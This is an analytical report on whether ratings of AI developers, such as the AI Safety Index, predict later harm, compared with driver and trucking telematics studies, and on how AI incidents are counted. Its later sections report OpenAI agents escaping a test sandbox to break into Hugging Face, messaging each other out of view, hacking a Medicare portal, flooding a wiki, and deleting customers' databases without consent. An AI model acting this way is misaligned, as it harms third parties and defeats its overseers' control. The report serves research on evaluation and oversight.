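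The lack of a fall in crashes is also weaker evidence against the law than it sounds. In 2015, the US Department of Transportation predicted that the law would prevent 1,844 crashes a year. That is only about 2% of the roughly 89,000 truck crashes a year implied by the rate of 1,717 a week, assuming both figures count the same kinds of crash. A study with nine months of data after the law could easily miss an effect that small. A later report from the department also found fewer hours violations, but confounding factors prevented it from settling the effect on safety, according to FreightWaves' *DOT: ‘Confounding factors’ hindering safety analysis of ELD mandate*. The 26% rise in unsafe-driving violations is more informative, because a change that large is much easier to detect.

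Delgado and colleagues found no such displacement. Drivers who used their phones less did not brake or accelerate harder. But putting down a phone is only inconvenient, while obeying the hours rules costs truckers money, and speeding is an obvious way to recover it. Whether people replace a monitored risk with an unmonitored one probably depends on how much they lose by complying, and the same may be true of AI developers.

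### Crashes across whole states

Reimers and Shiller counted crashes among all drivers in a state, because drivers who sign up for monitoring may already be safer than those who don't. If monitoring only drew safe drivers from one insurer to another, the state's total would not change, so a fall in the total would suggest that some people were driving more safely.

They used the fact that insurers introduced monitoring in different states at different times. Progressive began in six states in 2008 and had reached 43 by 2012, and four other insurers followed it from late 2010. The outcome was the number of vehicles involved in fatal accidents each year from 1994 to 2014. Their regression was

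ln(*V*ₛₜ) = β₀ + β₁*P*ₛₜ + β₂ ln(*R*ₛₜ) + μₛ + ηₜ + εₛₜ

*V*ₛₜ is the number of vehicles registered in state *s* that were in fatal accidents in year *t*, *P*ₛₜ is the number of insurers that had introduced monitoring there, and *R*ₛₜ is the number of registered vehicles. μₛ accounts for permanent differences between states, and ηₜ for changes that affected the whole country.

Each additional programme in a state was associated with 1.6% fewer vehicles in fatal accidents. The average state had 2.88 programmes in 2014, which implies a total reduction of about 4.6%. Surveys that year found that about 9% of drivers had enrolled. If the whole reduction came from those drivers, their risk must have fallen by about 51% (4.6 ÷ 9).

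A state might have improved its roads in the same year that monitoring arrived, so Reimers and Shiller looked at where accidents happened as well as where the vehicles came from. Better lighting in Alabama can't prevent an Alabama driver from crashing in Texas, but monitoring can. Cars from states with new monitoring programmes had fewer fatal accidents, even when the regression adjusted for how dangerous each place was that year. This rules out better roads as the cause, but not changes in the drivers. If a recession hit Alabama especially hard, for example, its residents would drive less in Texas too. The regression wouldn't account for this, because it adjusts for the number of registered vehicles, not the miles they travel.

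Jin and Vasserman, who studied one insurer, dispute Reimers and Shiller's dates for the start of monitoring. The dates for that insurer are up to four years earlier than its own records show, depending on the state. Jin and Vasserman attribute most of the discrepancy to early trials, in which the insurer was still developing the technology. They also cite an industry estimate that monitoring covered less than 4% of the market in 2014. If that is right, safer driving among enrolled drivers cannot explain all of the 4.6% reduction, because fatal accidents would have fallen by only about 4% even if enrolled drivers had had none.

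An effect this large is hard to believe with 9% enrolment. Insurers typically monitored each driver for one to six months, so many of the 9% no longer had a device. Even if all of them had still been driving 30% more safely, as Jin and Vasserman's volunteers did while monitored, the total would have fallen by only 2.7%.

Reimers and Shiller also found that the benefit was concentrated in a programme's first three years and was close to zero afterwards, which is odd because it should have grown as more people joined. They suggest that drivers go back to their old habits once monitoring ends, but new customers kept joining. Surveys cited in *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking* (Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, 2017) show that the share of Americans with this kind of policy rose from 4.5% in February 2013 to 8.5% in July 2014. If Jin and Vasserman are right about the dates, some of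 the years with the largest apparent benefit were years when the insurer was testing the device on a few customers.

The published version, *The Impacts of Telematics on Competition and Consumer Behavior in Insurance* (2019), still reports a "meaningful impact" on fatal accidents. Monitoring may well have prevented some, but something else probably explains much of the 4.6%.

### Braking and mileage among insured drivers

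Soleymanian and colleagues had far more detailed data but no comparison group. They studied 135,540 new customers of a large US insurer between 2012 and 2014, and 40,527 of them accepted a monitoring device. The device beeped when a driver braked hard, and the insurer sent a weekly email about the customer's driving. Drivers could keep the device for up to 26 weeks and then received a permanent discount that averaged 12%.

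The average driving score rose from 62.05 in the first week to 67.87 in the last, but about 35% of drivers left before the end. Those who stayed for all 26 weeks started with an average of 63.92, so about a third of the apparent improvement came from lower-scoring drivers leaving. To correct for this, Soleymanian and colleagues compared each driver's later weeks with the same driver's earlier ones. They estimate that drivers braked hard 21% less often after six months, with no change in mileage.

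The baseline for both results is the first week of monitoring, when drivers already knew that the insurer was watching. Anyone who started driving more gently or driving fewer miles on the day the device arrived would show no change, so the study can't rule out that monitoring reduces mileage.

The study also cannot show that monitoring caused the improvement in braking. Some customers were probably getting used to a new car, and some were new to driving. Younger drivers improved their scores faster than older ones, perhaps because they responded more to monitoring or because they were gaining experience. The working paper describes its results as the effect of monitoring, while the published version, *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking* (2019), more cautiously describes a relationship.

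Money may have mattered as well as feedback. Drivers improved more in states whose insurance rules lead to higher premiums, where the same percentage discount is worth more dollars. Feedback alone doesn't explain the difference, because everyone got the same kind. But drivers in those states may differ in other ways.

Reimers and Shiller report that Progressive found drivers who brake hard more than eight times in 500 miles to be 73% more likely to have an accident. The usual reason is presumably that these drivers follow too closely or look away from the road. A driver who responds to the beep by leaving more space will be safer, but one who only learns to press the pedal more softly may not be.

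The table lists the main studies in order of how well they exclude selection.

| Study | Control for selection | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delgado and colleagues | Random assignment, among volunteers who were already monitored | Handheld phone use (proxy) | 15–21% less with feedback and payment; no significant effect from either alone, or after both ended |
| Scott and colleagues | Compulsory for nearly all trucks; eight large companies as comparison | Hours violations and unsafe-driving violations (proxies); crashes | Single-truck businesses: 43% fewer hours violations, 26% more unsafe-driving violations; no fall in crashes at small companies |
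| Reimers and Shiller | All drivers in a state, with programmes starting at different times | Vehicles in fatal accidents | 1.6% fewer per programme, with disputed start dates |
| Soleymanian and colleagues | Same driver over time, with no unmonitored group | Hard braking and mileage (proxies) | 21% less hard braking; no change in mileage after the first week |

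## Ratings of AI developers today and what is known of their effects

No one appears to have published a comparison between any rating of AI developers and later harm. Insurers can compare a driver's score with later claims, and security raters can compare their scores with later breaches. Most ratings of AI developers are based on what companies write and promise, not on how their AI systems behave in use. The evidence that these ratings change what developers do comes mainly from the raters.

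### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine leading AI companies from A+ to F. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, publishes a new edition about every six months. It hopes that comparing companies in public will create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered public documents, news reports and test results up to 3 June. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts volunteered to grade the companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Not every expert graded every domain, and each chose how to weight the indicators. Grades convert to points on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A. A company's grade in a domain is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six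 domain grades.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
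| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

Risk assessment covers the tests a company runs, or lets outsiders run, for dangerous abilities. A safety framework is a company's written policy for limiting catastrophic risks. Existential safety covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Governance includes protection for whistleblowers.

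Little of the score depends on how AI systems behave. Four of the 37 indicators are results on benchmarks (standard sets of tests), and a fifth covers publicly reported incidents. The other 32 (86%) concern what companies publish, tell the institute or do as businesses, such as whether they offer rewards for finding faults and how they lobby. The five behavioural indicators are among the nine in the current harms domain, which makes up a sixth of the overall score. If a reviewer weighted those nine equally, the five would determine about 9% of the overall score.

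The institute can't verify what companies report and has to assume it is true. It also warns that benchmarks probably understate harm. Several reviewers pointed out that companies with strong benchmark results had still released products linked to serious harm.

A twice-yearly rating also goes out of date quickly. The previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), came out in December with evidence up to 8 November. By the time it was published, Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had each released a new model that the grades didn't cover.

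Mistral, which came last, objects that the index penalises companies that let others download and modify their models. It told Axios that its customers decide how to deploy the models and can add their own safety controls (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). Mistral is right that a developer's grade gives little information about how safe a particular deployment is, but its models also did badly on the benchmarks, and it had published no safety framework.

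### Other ratings of developers and their models

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored only companies' written policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They rated 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A definite commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best provision from any of the 12 frameworks for each criterion would score 54%.

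These scores measure whether a company has made a promise, not whether the promise is good or the company keeps it. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third in its ratings with 24%.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their training data, computing power, testing and customers' use of their models. IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The index rates openness, so a company could score highly by fully describing a dangerous model.

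FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) comes closer to rating the systems themselves, since it compares how well four models' safeguards resist deliberate misuse.

| Rating | What it rates | How often | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Company practices, mainly from documents | Twice a year | A nonprofit, with volunteer reviewers |
| Stelling and colleagues | Written safety frameworks | First in 2024, most recently in July 2026 | A nonprofit |
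| Wan and colleagues | Disclosure | About once a year | Mostly university researchers |
| FAR.AI | Safeguards of four models | As new models come out | A nonprofit |

None of these raters appears to charge the companies it rates, so they have no paying customers to please, but they may have other interests. Low grades support the Future of Life Institute's campaign for regulation, and Axios notes that the institute's panel includes several prominent researchers who are very worried about advanced AI. A panel sceptical of those worries might have given higher grades for the same evidence, though it might still have ranked the companies in the same order.

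Insurers have made less progress. Trout and colleagues want them to set prices using test scores and to consider whether an auditor has checked a customer's AI agents against a recognised standard, but they list the points scale for rating agents as still to be developed. Insurers would also struggle to check such a scale against claims, because most of the AI risk they cover falls under ordinary policies that neither mention nor price it.

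Security-rating firms such as Black Kite already score AI suppliers, but only on the security of the suppliers' own computers.

### Whether the scores predict harm

None of the raters above has published a test of whether its scores predict later harm. Grades in the AI Safety Index have instead fallen after harm occurred, as a security score drops once a breach is public. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's announcement of the December edition, attributes lower grades for current harms largely to incidents involving ChatGPT. OpenAI's grade in that domain fell from B in July to C− in December, although the institute also replaced some of the benchmarks in between.

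In 2026 the institute added an indicator for past incidents. This is reasonable, because companies with a bad record may well have more incidents. But future researchers would have to test whether the full score predicts harm better than a simple count of past incidents.

With only nine companies, the ranking would also need a correlation of about 0.7 with later harm before chance became an unlikely explanation. The comparison would have to adjust for exposure too. For example, OpenAI came second in the index, but eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) mentions that OpenAI's models had recently escaped a restricted cybersecurity test. The escape could mean that the grade was too high, or only that the models are unusually capable and get more testing.

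Raters also disagree with each other, as security-rating firms do. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only written commitments, whereas other raters also count things such as safety research. Both sets of scores can be accurate, but nobody knows in which set, if either, higher scores go with less harm. Agreement between raters would not always prove much either, because some ratings share sources. The institute grades safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, so the two are not independent.

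Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this gap, writing that raising the typical framework to the 54% level could make AI substantially safer, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". A prediction test would check that assumption.

### Changes that followed a rating

The transparency index provides the clearest sign that a rating changed behaviour. Its first edition, in 2023, scored ten companies on information they had already made public, and the average score was 37. For the second, in 2024, the researchers asked companies to submit reports. The average rose to 58, and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Because companies wrote these reports for the index, it very probably caused at least some of the disclosures. Some were minor, such as confirming that a company had not used human workers to create training data.

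In 2025 the average score fell to about 41. The researchers had changed many of the indicators and added companies such as xAI, so the averages aren't directly comparable. But Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, and some companies withheld facts they had disclosed before. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but it didn't disclose them for its 2025 model. The effect on disclosure may have been short-lived, as the effect of the spam emails in Asia seemed to be.

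Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle of the 2025 table. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. This would fit the US spam experiment, in which only the worst offenders responded to publicity.

The Future of Life Institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. His evidence was that more than half of them now answer it, after showing little interest at first. Anthropic and Google DeepMind began answering in December 2025, and Meta followed in 2026 after the institute recommended that it do so. These are effects of the index, since there would be no survey without it. But xAI stopped answering, and the total went from five of eight companies to five of nine. Companies also earn credit in the index for answering,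 though answering doesn't make their AI systems safer.

Publishing whistleblowing policies is a harder case. In July 2025, an earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish theirs in full, as OpenAI had done. That December, Anthropic published a policy for reporting breaches of its safety framework. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls this a meaningful step, though the policy doesn't cover other kinds of misconduct.

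AIWI, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies, was also pressing for publication. It started a campaign with more than 35 signatories in the same month as the institute's advice. AIWI has helped the institute assess whistleblowing policies, so these two sources of pressure overlapped. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) notes that this law, which includes whistleblower protections, would take effect on 1 January 2026, two weeks after the policy came out.

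The other three companies that received the same advice had not published a full policy by June 2026. Some companies resisted the campaign. The Information reports that one of them, which it doesn't name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. OpenAI's policy can't be credited to the index either. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI published it in October 2024 after a damaging public row, a month before the first edition of the index came out.

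### Weaker pledges and higher grades

Companies also ignored the raters' advice or moved in the opposite direction. In December 2025 the institute asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to replace the vague danger thresholds in their frameworks with measurable ones, and in July 2026 it asked all three again. It had also told OpenAI to lobby less against state safety laws, but in July the reviewers still criticised OpenAI for opposing California's law and changing its position on one in Illinois.

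The reviewers' most serious complaint was about promises to pause. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped commitments to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

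In February 2026, between two editions of the index, Anthropic released a revised framework that dropped the promise the reviewers cared about most. Its grade for safety frameworks still rose from C+ to B−, because the reviewers liked other parts of the document, such as its detailed definitions and its provision for outside reviews, and they combined everything into one grade. In this case, the index gave Anthropic little incentive to keep the promise.

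The broken pledges don't prove that ratings have no effect, because the companies might have retreated further or sooner without the index. Improvements are also hard to attribute to the ratings, since they might have happened anyway.

### Why a change in rank shows so little

Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the index and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta's rise in rank is weak evidence that it responded to its poor grade. In December, only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth. Meta's score then rose from 1.10 to 1.32, but it would have come fourth even at 1.10, because the two companies just above it, xAI and Z.ai, dropped to 0.65 and 0.88.

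Some of these changes probably reflect which companies answered the survey. Answering is one of the ten indicators in the information sharing domain, and the answers also supply evidence for other indicators. Meta answered in 2026 but not in December, and its grade in that domain rose from D− to D+. xAI answered in December but not in 2026, and its grade fell from C to D.

The institute also changed its method, adding indicators for past incidents and for military use of AI. Two of the eight reviewers left and one joined. Since the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can't recalculate the scores using only the reviewers who took part both times. If four reviewers graded each domain, and the newcomer gave Meta one full grade more than a departing reviewer would have, Meta's overall score would rise by 0.25, more than it actually gained. Letter grades can also make small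 changes look large. OpenAI went from C+ to C when its score fell by only 0.03.

There is also no suitable comparison group of unrated companies. The institute tries to cover the developers of the most capable models, so those it leaves out are mostly smaller or less advanced. That rules out a difference-in-differences analysis like Jin and Vasserman's.

Laws, lawsuits, incidents and leadership changes also affected these companies, and any of them could have influenced the companies more than a D grade did. The Future of Life Institute itself says that Meta, xAI and others published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the US and the EU. According to Stelling and colleagues, California's law allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, which gives companies a strong reason to revise their frameworks, and perhaps to promise less. Meta also faced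 a $375 million jury finding over children's safety, and the reviewers noticed a change in its attitude to AI risk after a leadership reshuffle.

### The raters' case for grading first

The raters have reason not to wait for proof that their scores predict harm. Stelling and colleagues point out that aviation and other dangerous industries learned gradually from accidents. Some possible AI accidents, such as the release of an engineered pathogen or the loss of control over an autonomous system, could be irreversible, so a rater that waited for enough of them to test its score would be far too late.

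Trout and colleagues make a related argument about ordinary losses. They estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, so claims data will always describe older and weaker systems. They would use test results in place of claims, much as cyber insurers use simulated attacks. But test results also go out of date when systems change this quickly, and a test that has never predicted a loss may be measuring the wrong thing.

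Ratings can also be useful without predicting anything. Stelling and colleagues argue that when one company publishes detailed danger thresholds or hires outside auditors, its competitors find it harder to claim that doing so is impractical. A detailed assessment shows each company what to fix. Repeated scoring can reveal that a company has quietly weakened a promise, a change that an outsider might otherwise miss in a long policy document. Regulators, investors and customers can use the same information.

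These arguments support publishing the evidence more strongly than they support combining it into a single grade. Stelling and colleagues published a score, a quotation and their reasoning for each of 780 pairs of company and criterion, so a reader who disagrees with the weights can ignore the total. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman likewise describes AI Lab Watch as mostly a collection of information. He doesn't "feel great about the numbers", though he thinks they are much better than nothing. They may be, for a journalist or a campaigner who wants to know what companies have promised. But an insurer that set premiums by these grades, or a government that bought only from companies with a C or better, would be relying on a link between grades and harm that no one has yet tested.

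## Choosing and counting the AI harms a rating should predict

Testing whether ratings of AI developers predict harm requires first choosing which harm to count. Harm from AI could mean a chatbot's wrong answer or a fatal crash in a self-driving car, and a score that predicts one may be useless for predicting the other. Security ratings have this problem on a smaller scale, since a model trained on one kind of cyberattack does worse at predicting another.

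The rater also has to choose which outcome the rating should predict before seeing the results. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI incidents into 24 types of risk. Suppose a rating has no predictive value, and the rater tests it against each type separately at the usual 5% significance level. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. The rater could then advertise only that result.

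Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, suggest stating the outcome as a question with four parts: who is at risk, what exposes them, what event counts, and over what period. One such question would be "Among businesses that let an AI agent edit their files, how many lose data each year because the agent deleted it without being told to?" A question in this form defines both what to count and what to divide it by.

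### Where the counts could come from

| Source | Coverage | Delay | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public incident databases | Mostly incidents that reach the news | Days to months | More dramatic harms, large companies and English-language reports |
| Legally required reports | Serious incidents at companies the law covers | 2 to 15 days in the EU, but only to authorities | Narrow legal definitions |
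| Insurance claims | Losses that someone had insured | Until the customer claims, often longer | No record of uninsured or excluded losses |
| Developers' disclosures | What a developer finds and chooses to publish | Often months | More incidents from developers that search hard and publish |
| Near misses | Events that could have done serious harm but didn't | Often never public | More reports after an accident, fewer where people fear blame |

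Public databases are the largest source of recorded AI incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues merged three of them and found 9,001 separate incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. Companies rarely report incidents themselves. The researchers could match 1,901 incidents to companies' filings with the US securities regulator, but the companies disclosed only 33 of these (1.7%) in the filings.

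The number of incidents depends heavily on what counts as one. Mengesha and colleagues searched two databases for US cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. In the OECD's monitor, which uses software to pick out news stories, they found 77 matching entries, which came down to three cases after they removed duplicates and general articles. In the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers' submissions, they found 12 entries, but a few described whole platforms, so the estimated number of harmful events was between 10,014 and 110,025.

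Harms that develop slowly often go unreported. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that anyone would report. The share of harms that gets reported also changes over time. Trout and colleagues expect reporting to rise with public interest in AI and fall as people get used to it, and they suspect that under-reporting is the much larger problem.

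A database that missed 90% of incidents could still be used to test a rating if it missed the same share of each developer's incidents. But journalists write more about well-known companies, so the share missed probably differs between developers.

Legally required reports should be more consistent, but outsiders can't see them. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to authorities within 2 to 15 days, according to *Scheming in the wild* (2026). Mengesha and colleagues point out that the authorities have no duty to combine or publish the reports. California's law doesn't require publication either, and it covers only a handful of developers and the most serious events. A similar New York law takes effect in 2027. A regulator could use such reports to test a rating, and the reports may become quite detailed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a draft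 of the EU's code of practice asked developers for the chain of events and a root cause analysis.

Insurance claims provided the best tests of security scores and driving scores, but *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) says that no history of settled claims exists yet for AI agents. Even when such claims arrive, they may be hard to identify. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that the same AI failure could lead to a claim for a cyberattack, professional negligence or employment discrimination, depending on who sues whom. Some insurers now exclude AI losses, so those losses will disappear from their data even if they happen just as often.

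Near misses are more common than disasters, but usually only the developer can see them. OpenAI, for example, has AI models review millions of users' conversations for behaviour that breaks its rules. A rise in reported near misses may also mean only that people have become more willing to report them. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites research finding that voluntary reports in US commercial aviation tend to increase after accidents, and that pilots in Greece hold back reports because they fear blame.

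### Three months to hear about a breach

OpenAI's record in 2026 illustrates most of these problems. In July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, its agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had begun leaving each other messages on an internal system in May. One team saw some of this activity that month, but the leaders who responded to a related outage in July didn't understand its significance. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company disclosed its part on 21 July.

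The public learned of that break-in within days because the victim noticed it, which did not happen in a second case. On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. It retrieved public and non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents released in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public. The prime minister's office heard nine days later, and *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's announcement on 24 September.

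Delays like this can spoil a test of prediction. The July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index used evidence up to 3 June, so the breach is a fair test of its grades. Counting only incidents after the publication date would leave it out. But if incidents are dated by when they become public, a score could appear to predict a breach that had already happened when the rater gathered its evidence. Allmendinger and colleagues could establish when the harm began for only 54% of their matched incidents.

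After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI set up a page for reporting its agents' misbehaviour. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first reports under OpenAI's new disclosure rules. By 16 October the page listed 19 cases, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). They dated from January to 6 October, with most from May or June. The four newest additions all happened in June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September.

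The nineteen cases are not a full count of the times OpenAI's agents misbehaved. Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) reported in early October that the company had warned more than 100 organisations. One case can affect several organisations, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large. Outsiders have also found misbehaviour that OpenAI had kept to itself. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how researchers discovered about 17,000 posts by agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU's code sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that an episode like this doesn't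 fit neatly into either category.

A rating of OpenAI's products could reasonably leave out both the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during internal tests with reduced safeguards, and the Medicare case, which involved an internal agent without the usual protections. A rating of OpenAI as a developer would need to count both.

### How a careful developer can look worse

A developer that publishes its failures will have more of them on record than one that doesn't. Even a warning can add to the total. In December 2025 OpenAI said its coming models could pose serious cybersecurity risks, and the OECD's monitor logged the statement as an "AI hazard" in *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025). Another entry, *OpenAI Uncovers and Controls Harmful 'Personas' in AI Models* (2025), covers research in which OpenAI found a source of bad behaviour and developed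 ways to reverse it. A rater that counted every entry would penalise OpenAI for both the warning and the research.

Searching harder for harms also makes a developer's record look worse. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026) reports that OpenAI was reviewing roughly 50 petabytes of data. Without a large search, OpenAI might never have found the Medicare breach, and its record would look cleaner.

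Heavy use also increases the count. In Allmendinger and colleagues' data, OpenAI has more incidents than any company listed with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. Anthropic comes third among the companies outside that group. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got the three best grades in the AI Safety Index. They may deserve those grades and still have more incidents than Mistral, simply because far more people use their products. (Alphabet's total also includes incidents from Google Search and its other businesses.)

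Mengesha and colleagues separate three things that a raw count of harms combines: how much people use a system, how often it causes harm per use, and how likely anyone is to record the harm.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in a year | 500 million | 50 million |
| True incidents per 10 million tasks | 1 | 4 |
| True incidents | 50 | 20 |
| Share recorded | 60% | 15% |
| Recorded incidents | 30 | 3 |
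| Recorded incidents per 10 million tasks | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Developer B is four times as dangerous per task as Developer A, but A has ten times as many recorded incidents. Dividing each developer's incidents by its number of tasks reduces the error but makes the two look equally safe. To correct the remaining error, we would need to know what share of each developer's incidents goes unrecorded.

One partial solution is to count only harms that somebody other than the developer would notice, such as deaths, deleted databases or break-ins that the victim detects. The count then depends much less on how candid the developer is. But this leaves fewer incidents to test the rating against, and it would have missed the Medicare breach.

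### Exposure

The self-harm study shows how much the measured trend in harm can depend on whether exposure is taken into account. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that US users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot responded badly rose by about 70%, from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share of these conversations fell from 60% to 33%.

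These figures had to be pieced together from OpenAI's published user numbers, web-traffic data and OpenAI's own estimates of how often its models respond badly. They use OpenAI's rates for all chatbots because Google, for one, hadn't published equivalent figures for Gemini. They may be reasonable estimates for the whole market, but using the same rates for every chatbot means they can't show whether one developer's is safer than another's.

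Even with good data, the choice of unit can change which product looks more dangerous. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users who each spend a minute a week with it, and a coding agent has 100,000 users who each run it for 40 hours a week. If each product causes 20 incidents a week, the coding agent causes 100 times as many incidents per user, but the chatbot causes 24 times as many per hour of use.

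The unit should be an opportunity for the harm in question. For deleted files, that would be a task in which an agent has permission to delete files. Xu and colleagues would also record the customer, the task and the agent's actions for every job, since the possible loss depends on all three. A developer or an insurer might be able to collect these records, but an outside rater generally can't.

### Whose incident is it?

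OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleted customers' files and entire databases without their consent, and attributes this to the model misinterpreting what users had asked for and allowed. It seems fair to count the losses against OpenAI because it built the model. But if another company had sold the agent and given it unrestricted access to a live database, that company could also have prevented the loss, as could a customer who ignored a warning to make backups.

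The answer to this question varies across databases and studies. When hackers exploited one of Meta's AI systems, the AI Incident Database listed the hackers as deployers alongside Meta. Allmendinger and colleagues count only the organisations that provided or deployed the system, and leave out the maker of an underlying model. Under that rule, if a retailer builds a faulty chatbot on OpenAI's model, the incident counts against the retailer, not OpenAI. The rule made no difference to their results, but it could matter a great deal in a test of developers' ratings.

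Deployers also seem harder to identify than developers. The researchers had two AI models label the same incidents and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Across three runs, kappa was 0.86 to 0.92 for the system's provider but 0.66 to 0.84 for its deployer.

Insurance claims won't settle whether a developer or its customer caused a harm, because claims depend on how contracts assign liability. Xu and colleagues note that AI providers often disclaim responsibility for their customers' losses. A claim would then appear under the customer's name even if the model caused the loss. To rate developers, it is probably sensible to count every incident involving a developer's model, then repeat the analysis without those that a deployer or user could easily have prevented. A result that appears in only one of the two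 analyses is weak evidence.

### How many incidents a test needs

Suppose we divide developers into a well-rated and a badly rated group with equal exposure, and want to know whether the badly rated group has a higher incident rate. With *D* independent incidents in total, the variance of the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates is about 4/*D*. For an 80% chance of getting a significant result in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the logarithm of the true ratio must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero. This gives

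incidents needed = 7.84 / (0.25 × (ln ratio)²)

where 7.84 is 2.8² and 0.25 is the product of the two groups' shares of exposure (0.5 × 0.5). Detecting a doubled rate takes about 65 incidents, and detecting a 30% increase takes about 456. If the well-rated developers have 90% of the exposure, which is plausible given how popular they are, 0.25 becomes 0.09 and the 65 becomes 181.

The 9,001 incidents on record may be too few to test a rating, because the test can count only incidents of the chosen type that occurred at the rated developers after the rating. The 19 OpenAI cases cover only one company, and a careful search of the OECD's monitor found only three self-harm cases in a year.

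Incidents are also not independent. Most of the 19 cases date from May or June, so some may share a cause, such as a flaw in how OpenAI was training its models at the time. If incidents come in batches of five that share a cause, about 325 of them provide as much information as 65 independent ones.

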